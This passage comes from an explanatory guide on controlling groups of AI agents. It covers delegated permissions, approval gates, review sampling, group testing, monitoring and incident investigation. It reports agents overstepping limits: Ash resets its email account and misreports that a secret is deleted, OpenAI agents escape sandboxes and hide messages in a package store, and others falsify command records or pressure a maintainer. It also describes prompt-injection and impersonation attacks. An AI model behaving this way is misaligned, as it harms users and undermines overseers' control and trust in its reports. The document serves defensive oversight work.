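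| Sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB | Let them pile up until the mail server stopped working, without telling the owner | A storage limit for each sender |
| Took the owner's display name and opened a new private chat | Deleted its own files and handed over administrator access | The harness checks the account's permanent ID |
| Edited a shared rulebook that the agent consulted | Tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the chat server | Only the owner can edit the agent's rules |

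The impersonation failed at first because the agent already knew the outsider from that chat and noticed that the account's ID had not changed along with the name. It worked in a new chat, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and relied on the name and tone. The rulebook attack could also have spread, because the agent sent another agent a link to the rulebook without being asked.

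These agents showed some judgement. They refused to forge the sender of an email, alter stored messages or pass on malicious instructions hidden in an image. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt at manipulation, and the two agreed to be more careful.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples of each weakness, so the trial can't show how often an ordinary agent would fail. The software was also an early version with many faults. But they identify one cause of failure that better software won't easily remove. A model receives its instructions and its data as text in the same context window, and nothing in the text proves who wrote it. The harness can identify which account sent a message, so the harness, rather than the model, should control what that account may ask for.

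### Permissions that shrink as work is passed down

When an agent passes on part of its task, the agent that takes it needs access only to what that part requires. The harness can enforce this by limiting a worker's permissions to

(what the delegating agent may grant) ∩ (what the task needs)

where ∩ means the items that appear in both lists. A handover can then remove permissions but never add any, however long the chain becomes. Budgets need a similar rule. The amounts that an orchestrator gives its workers, together with what it spends itself, have to fit within its own budget. Otherwise each of 20 workers could spend the whole amount.

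The rule concerns what an agent may grant, which can include tools it cannot use itself. For example, the manager in the sepsis experiment had no tools for editing code, but its coding agents needed them.

Agents at the end of a chain are also poorly placed to notice a bad instruction because they know least about the purpose of the work. Tomašev and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to challenge requests, because training favours agreement and following instructions. Narrow permissions reduce the damage when such an agent follows a bad instruction.

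In the invented contracts job, suppose a supplier hides an instruction in its contract for any AI to email the other suppliers' prices to a certain address. A worker that can open only one folder and has no email tool can't follow it. But the worker might copy the instruction into its notes, which the orchestrator reads, and the orchestrator can see every supplier's prices. Limiting the worker's permissions doesn't prevent this, so the orchestrator shouldn't have an email tool either. A worker might also ask an agent with more permissions to act for it, so the harness should check such a request against the permissions of the worker that made it.

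### A separate gate for actions nobody can undo

An agent with permission to send email can send bad emails as well as good ones. A person or an independent check should therefore review each irreversible action, or each batch of them, just before it happens.

Such a gate works only if the right person controls it. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Ash had agreed to keep an outsider's secret, and the outsider then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it proposed resetting its email account. It twice asked the outsider, rather than its owner, to confirm, and the outsider agreed both times. The reset wiped Ash's own email set-up, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

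In the contracts example, no agent needs the ability to send a letter. The workers save drafts, the head of procurement approves them, and ordinary software sends exactly the approved text. If an agent changes a word after approval, the software should require a new approval, since a letter sent by mistake could bind the company.

Companies can also make some actions reversible, so fewer need a gate. They can keep deleted files for a month or hold outgoing letters for an hour. They can also limit the damage from an unnoticed error by sending 50 letters and waiting for the first replies before sending the other 550. But once an agent has given 124 email records to a stranger, nobody can take them back, so sending data out of the company should need a gate even when the agent only means to answer a question.

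### OpenAI's safeguards after its pauses

OpenAI interrupted some of its work twice in the months after the July incident. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. SecurityWeek reported that the company also rearranged its network so that an agent that breaks out of one job can't reach the internet or internal systems just by breaking out.

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by using a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job, according to 日本時事新聞. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

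OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes four layers of safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alarm.

OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages. During research it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without internet access and monitors all their output. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so safety depends more on how the model itself behaves. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to a new stage. A company could do something similar with a new team of agents by starting it on copies of old contracts and giving it current ones only after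 it has done well.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it. If the control system breaks down, the models stop too. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to detect a problem and decide to intervene. In September, detection took minutes, and most of the delay came after a person had started looking. A company therefore also has to decide in advance who may order a stop and on what evidence.

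OpenAI wants to go further and require a structured safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes matching the rigor of aviation safety arguments as an aspiration. The descriptions of all these safeguards come from OpenAI itself.

### What happens to review when output doubles

Limits on agents reduce the number of things that can go wrong, but people still have to judge the results, and the number of people who can do this grows slowly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

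The company reached its goal in ten months. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month before the goal was set and 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest was due to AI. Because more people were contributing, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

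| Measure of review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | about 2 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The first row shows the load relative to early 2025. For every 100 pull requests before the goal, there were about 310 later, so the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment.

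The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. This is some evidence that much of the lost review had not been catching serious faults, or that automated review had replaced it. But a faulty change can stay in place for a long time, and the study had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain. The developers also knew what they had asked their AI tools to do, whereas a reviewer of work from an agent organisation may be the first person to see it.

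Human review is thin elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular public projects, and agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. The evidence is less clear on whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

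### How often people approve or interrupt an agent

Anthropic measured how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, in a study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users have to approve each action by default, but they can turn on automatic approval for all of them. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The figure was above 40% among users with around 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News.

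Experienced users therefore seem to stop approving every step and instead watch the agents, stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, since most steps are harmless. But it requires someone to be watching, and stepping in comes too late if the action can't be undone.

The figures don't prove that experience causes the change. People who use an agent 750 times probably trusted it more, or had easier tasks, from the start. Anthropic also notes that some users may be changing a default setting to suit them. And an agent that runs without asking for approval may do more in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt.

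### What approval gates catch and what they cost

An approval gate can stop a serious mistake that no fixed limit would have caught, because a person can see that a permitted action makes no sense. A gate on the email account, controlled by the owner, would have saved Ash's set-up. A gate also gives a company a record of who approved what.

Requiring human approval delays the agents' work. Suppose 20 agents each request approval six times an hour, and one person needs a minute to judge each request. That person has 120 minutes of work every hour and falls further behind all day while the agents wait. If each agent makes only one request an hour, the reviews take 20 minutes.

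Frequent requests can also turn approval into routine clicking. If one request in 500 is harmful and a person sees 160 a day, they will correctly approve every request for about three days between harmful ones. They probably won't keep reading each request carefully. In the study by He and colleagues, approvals without comment increased, which is consistent with this worry, but the study doesn't show that those approvals let more faults through.

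A company can keep the benefit of human review while asking for it less often. OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, a feature that assesses potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user, 日本時事新聞 reports. People then see fewer requests, and a larger share of them deserve attention. But the software can misjudge an action and let it through, so actions that are always serious, such as sending a contract or deleting records, should go to a person regardless of the software's assessment. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to keep track of what people no longer read.

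### One day of review for 600 files

In the invented contracts job, each file contains a contract, its register entry and its renewal letter. The specification has a lawyer read 100 contracts. At 10 minutes each, this takes about 17 hours, or just over two working days. Suppose the company can spare one person for one eight-hour day. That person can check

480 ÷ 10 = 48 files

which is 8% of the 600. As before, assume that either 12 files contain isolated errors or 60 share the same error.

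If the 48 files are a random sample, each error has a 92% chance of falling outside it. The sample has about a 37% chance (roughly 0.92¹²) of missing all 12 isolated errors, so it has about a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance of missing all 60 shared errors is below 1%.

Once a reviewer finds one instance of a shared error, a text search can find the other 59. Finding an isolated error doesn't help locate the others, and on average the sample contains only one of the 12. A day of human review is therefore a good way to discover a misunderstanding that all the workers share, but the company should leave scattered slips mainly to automatic checks and reviewing agents.

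These chances assume that the person notices every error in the files they read. Someone who notices 80% would find at least one isolated error about 55% of the time. Rushing doesn't help, because someone who reads twice as many files but notices only half the errors still has a 63% chance, and gets more tired.

A purely random sample would probably miss most of the contracts where a mistake costs the most. Suppose an error costs €50,000 in 18 of the files, because the renewal is large or the supplier group is close to the €5 million cap, and €500 in any other file. With an error rate of 2%, checking one of the 18 saves €1,000 on average, compared with €10 for any other file.

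The person should check all 18, which takes three hours, and spend the other five hours on 30 files chosen at random from the remaining 582.

| How the person spends the day | At least one of 12 isolated errors | At least one of 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 48 random files | about 63% | over 99% |
| 18 high-value and 30 random files, errors spread over all 600 | about 63% | over 99% |
| 18 high-value and 30 random files, no errors in the high-value ones | about 47% | about 96% |
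| The 48 most valuable files, no errors among them | 0% | 0% |

The third row is the bad case for the mixed plan, but even there the plan is almost as likely as the random sample to find a shared error. Moving the 18 high-value checks to ordinary files would raise that chance by about three percentage points. Since 60 shared errors would cost €30,000, the increase is worth about €900, plus €180 for the isolated errors those checks would find. Checking the 18 high-value files instead saves €18,000. The last row shows why the person shouldn't spend the whole day on valuable files, since they would never see a clause that appears only in small suppliers' contracts.

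The person should review the random files first. If 60 of the 582 ordinary files share an error, the person will reach one after about ten files on average, within the first two hours. The company can then correct all 60, so the person spends the rest of the day on files without that error. Software should draw the sample after the agents have finished, so that no agent can predict which files the person will open.

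If the 30 random files are all correct, the head of procurement can approve the ordinary letters as a batch and the 18 valuable ones individually. A clean sample that small can still miss many errors, so the company should send the batch in stages. If the sample contains an isolated error, the head of procurement has to decide whether to spend a second day reading files. Reading 100 random files instead of 48 would raise the chance of including at least one of 12 isolated errors from 63% to 89%, but about ten of the errors would still be in unread files.

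## Testing and monitoring the group as a whole

A person who reads finished files can find a wrong entry in the register, but can't tell whether five agents noticed the mistake and didn't report it. To learn that, a company has to test how the agents behave together and keep monitoring them once the real work starts.

### Why good agents don't guarantee a good group

Tests of a single agent leave out much of what it encounters in a group, such as messages from other agents and assignments that show only part of the job. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that operators can't use such tests to predict how a team running on the same model will behave.

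Large groups also make rare behaviour likely. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful during a run. A hundred test runs with one agent would have a 90% chance of never showing it. But if 1,200 agents run independently, the chance that at least one does it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

One agent may be enough to start a behavior in the group, because others can copy it. In July 2026, the main message exchange among OpenAI's agents began when one agent asked for help.

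### A test plan for groups

The company should run these tests on copies of its data, with every outside action switched off, because some of the tests are meant to provoke trouble.

1. Run the single-agent baseline on the same task. As a target for their teams, Srinivasan and colleagues took the range between single agents with and without the extra safety sentences, widened to allow for chance.
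2. Repeat the group run about 30 times and study the worst three runs as well as the average. Thirty runs have a 96% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth of all possible runs, while ten have only a 65% chance.
3. Plant a fault that the single agent noticed, and record which agents saw it and what each did. An agent may fix the fault, report it, leave it to someone else, explain it away or ignore it. If no agent saw it, somebody needs the job of looking. If several saw it and none reported it, they need a clear duty to report and someone to report to.
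4. Give two agents conflicting orders. In the invented contracts job, the orchestrator could have orders to deliver by 17:00 whatever happens, and the safety lead orders to hold everything until it has checked every total. The group passes if an agent takes the conflict to the head of procurement, and fails if one agent quietly overrides the other.
5. Change the conditions midway, for instance by lowering the spending cap, and check whether the agents change what they are doing.
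6. Scale up in stages, and repeat the earlier tests at each stage. A test with five agents could have missed the change that Flint and colleagues found in groups of six or more.

Thirty full runs of the contracts job would use 720 million tokens. If the company starts with five workers and 60 contracts, each run would use about 2.4 million tokens, so 30 runs would use about as many as three full runs. The company could then try ten workers with 200 contracts before going to 20 workers with all 600.

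### A hundred agents in a simulated town

A group of agents can appear to work well and still fail to respond when conditions change. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of Lakeside, part of the Nepalese city of Pokhara, with 100 agents. The agents worked shifts, bought food and could talk to each other, and some owned businesses and could change their prices and wages. The town had 762 places and 3,981 menu items, and software tracked every rupee. Most runs covered two simulated weeks and used a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B.

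The researchers compared quiet towns, where a tourist arrived every two hours on average, with busy ones, where six arrived every hour.

| | Quiet town | Busy town | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue of each such business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
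| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | no significant change |

More businesses made sales in the busy towns than in the quiet ones, and each sold about three times as much, but almost none of the extra money reached the workers. Wages were 90% of revenue in the quiet towns and 20% in the busy ones. Agents could have changed prices, but they used the pricing tool only about 18 times in a run of about 28,000 tool calls.

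Money given directly to agents hardly moved either. One day into some runs, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees. Thirteen days later they still held 96.7% of it. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

The study has several limits. The figures in the table come from separate runs with steady demand, so they show how the town behaved at each level of tourism, not how it reacted to a sudden jump. The cash gift is better evidence of how agents respond to a change during a run, because the other 80 agents experienced the same events without it. Regmi and colleagues did only eight or nine runs at each level of tourism, all on one map. The menus started with fixed prices, and the researchers didn't test whether a reminder would have led owners to reconsider prices or wages. Many real cafés keep the same prices for longer than two weeks, so the unchanged menus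 are less surprising than the unchanged wages.

### What the town teaches about testing

This town would have passed a test that counted completed transactions, since about 96% of the agents' economic actions succeeded. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand what ought to change, and measure that. In the invented contracts job, suppose the company lowers the cap from €5 million to €4 million when half the letters are finished. The number of finished letters would keep rising as before, so the tester should check whether the agents go back and hold the finished letters of any supplier group that has reached the new cap.

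Averages can also hide one part that hardly works. Invitations to talk failed about 95% to 97% of the time, mainly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join. The agents kept sending them, and in one run they received the same error message 3,894 times. An early, simplified check with three tools had shown 100% success. Regmi and colleagues say this check would have concealed the problem, and advise testing tools by replaying requests recorded in full runs.

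Longer runs changed one of the conclusions. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, although only one run lasted 26 weeks. Rankings can keep shifting after a short test ends, so a group that will work for months needs at least one long test.

Replacing the model with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared, and economic actions failed about twice as often. A company should therefore repeat its group tests whenever it changes the model, even if the new one does better alone.

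### What to watch in a live group

Few signs have only one explanation, so each is a reason to look closer and not proof of a fault.

| Sign | Possible harmless reason | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| More messages per finished task | The tasks have become harder | Agents are going in circles or waiting for a decision that nobody has the job of making |
| Duplicated work | The plan includes double-checking | Assignments overlap, or agents can't see what others have done |
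| A growing pile of unmerged changes | The reviewer is busy | Agents are making conflicting changes or abandoning their work |
| Sudden agreement | All the agents received new evidence | They copied an early answer or share a mistake |
| Messages in an unexpected place | An agent found a handy place for notes | Agents are getting around limits on communication |
| A problem noticed but not reported | The agent fixed it | Each agent left it to another, or none knew whom to tell |

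The test runs show the normal range for each measure. If agents in the contracts job sent two messages per finished contract during testing and now send six, a person should find out why. They should also investigate a sharp fall, because the agents may have moved their conversation elsewhere. Good figures can also be misleading, as the high merge rates were in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

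To find an unexpected channel, a company has to monitor what its shared services store, as well as the agents' official messages. The part of the package store that OpenAI's agents mainly used for messages held about 20 million entries. Of these, 1.2 million began with "zz", which the agents put at the start of their messages. METR estimates that fewer than 5% of the remaining entries looked like ordinary use.

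Unreported problems are the hardest to detect because they often appear only in an agent's reasoning, or in a log showing that it opened a faulty file and carried on. Somebody has to read these records to find the problems.

### What happens when AI does the reading

People can't read everything that a large group of agents produces. A transcript of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. METR's investigation included roughly 1,300 transcripts, and reading that many of this length would take one person more than 30 working years.

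AI agents let METR study this material in a few days on site. OpenAI eventually allowed METR to process 400 million tokens a minute, and the investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. But the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly.

An AI reader can also play down what it finds. In one transcript, an agent used stolen login details to propose malicious code for a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look innocent. The AI summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another agent review the case, and that agent suggested the summary may have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the first agent's peers had approved it. METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but no person could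 have done the work in the time available.

Agents may also falsify the records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR studied, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that companies should treat agents' transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as critical to security. In practice, the harness should write the logs where no agent can change them.

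Automatic monitors have weaknesses too. METR reports that its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

A company can test its AI reader much as it tests the group, by adding transcripts with planted misconduct and counting how many the reader catches. The reader should quote the passage behind every finding, and a person should check some of those quotations. The person should also read a few randomly chosen stretches where the reader found nothing, since the findings don't include what it missed.

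### The records an investigator needs

When something goes wrong, a summary of events is rarely enough to explain it. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that the public account doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the command hidden in the email for a request from its user, or recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway. Copilot's reasoning records could help settle which was true.

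Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden commands.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

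They recommend putting some information in every incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Record | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant extracts with private details removed | All inputs, outputs and reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and version, and settings that aren't sensitive | Training and design documents, a log of changes, and secure access to the same version |
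| Tools | Each tool's version, and what it let the agent do | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, and how the agent got access |

Without these identifiers, people may be unable to trace an agent at all. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists possible agent activity on public websites, including searches of historical newspapers. Neither the model nor the operator behind those searches is known.

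Besides what a single agent's log records, a group's log should show who sent each message, who read it, and which assignment each task came from. METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, partly because the agents' computers had been reset.

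Full logs contain private and confidential information, which is a good reason not to keep them forever. At the time of the 2025 proposal, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Under a 30-day limit, the first notes that OpenAI's agents left on 12 May 2026 would have been erased more than five weeks before the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases, or when an investigation begins.

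### METR's proposal for independent investigations

Records from a single incident can show what agents did, but an investigator may need to run the model again to learn why they did it. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

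The investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for what in training caused the behaviour and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

This requires much more access than companies usually give. Investigators would need to run the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so investigators could first do a narrower one and publish the basic facts.

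METR's own August investigation fell well short of this. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't run the research model or examine its training, so they couldn't test where the agents' behaviour came from.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated a July incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute first reported what had happened, then studied the separate question of why the model had acted this way. Anthropic also did its own analysis.

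All this still depends largely on companies' consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the July attack. They called for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

### Finding a cause when many agents contributed

A common test for a cause is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it, but this works badly for groups. In the invented contracts job, suppose four workers each draft a €2 million renewal letter for suppliers with the same owner, and all four letters go out. Removing any one letter would cut the total from €8 million to €6 million, which is still over the €5 million cap, so by this test no worker caused the breach. If only three letters had gone out, removing any one would cut the total to €4 million, so by the same test all three workers caused the breach equally. Yet none of them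 broke its assignment if the owner table listed the suppliers as unrelated.

Ezell and colleagues instead treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes and look for the points where somebody could have intervened. Here the company could correct the owner table, have the safety lead check it against an outside source, or make the software block the letters.

People can reasonably attribute the same incident to different causes. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two researchers on a series of incidents in which agents hacked outside systems. One of them, Mitchell, said "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and argued that talk of rogue AI obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. The other, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety lab Apollo Research, stressed that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorised. The same incident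 can be a reason to change both how people set up the tests, as Mitchell's explanation suggests, and how developers train the models, as Hobbhahn's does.

A bad action alone doesn't show why the agent took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. In a group, an agent may also have mistaken a peer's request for a legitimate instruction.

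Where possible, an investigator should rerun the job from a saved point with one suspected cause removed. Agents behave differently from run to run, so this takes many reruns. If the contracts group breaks the cap in 20 of 30 reruns with the faulty owner table and in 2 of 30 with a corrected one, the table was an important cause, though other things contributed. The reruns need the same model version, settings and files, so the company has to save them before anything goes wrong.
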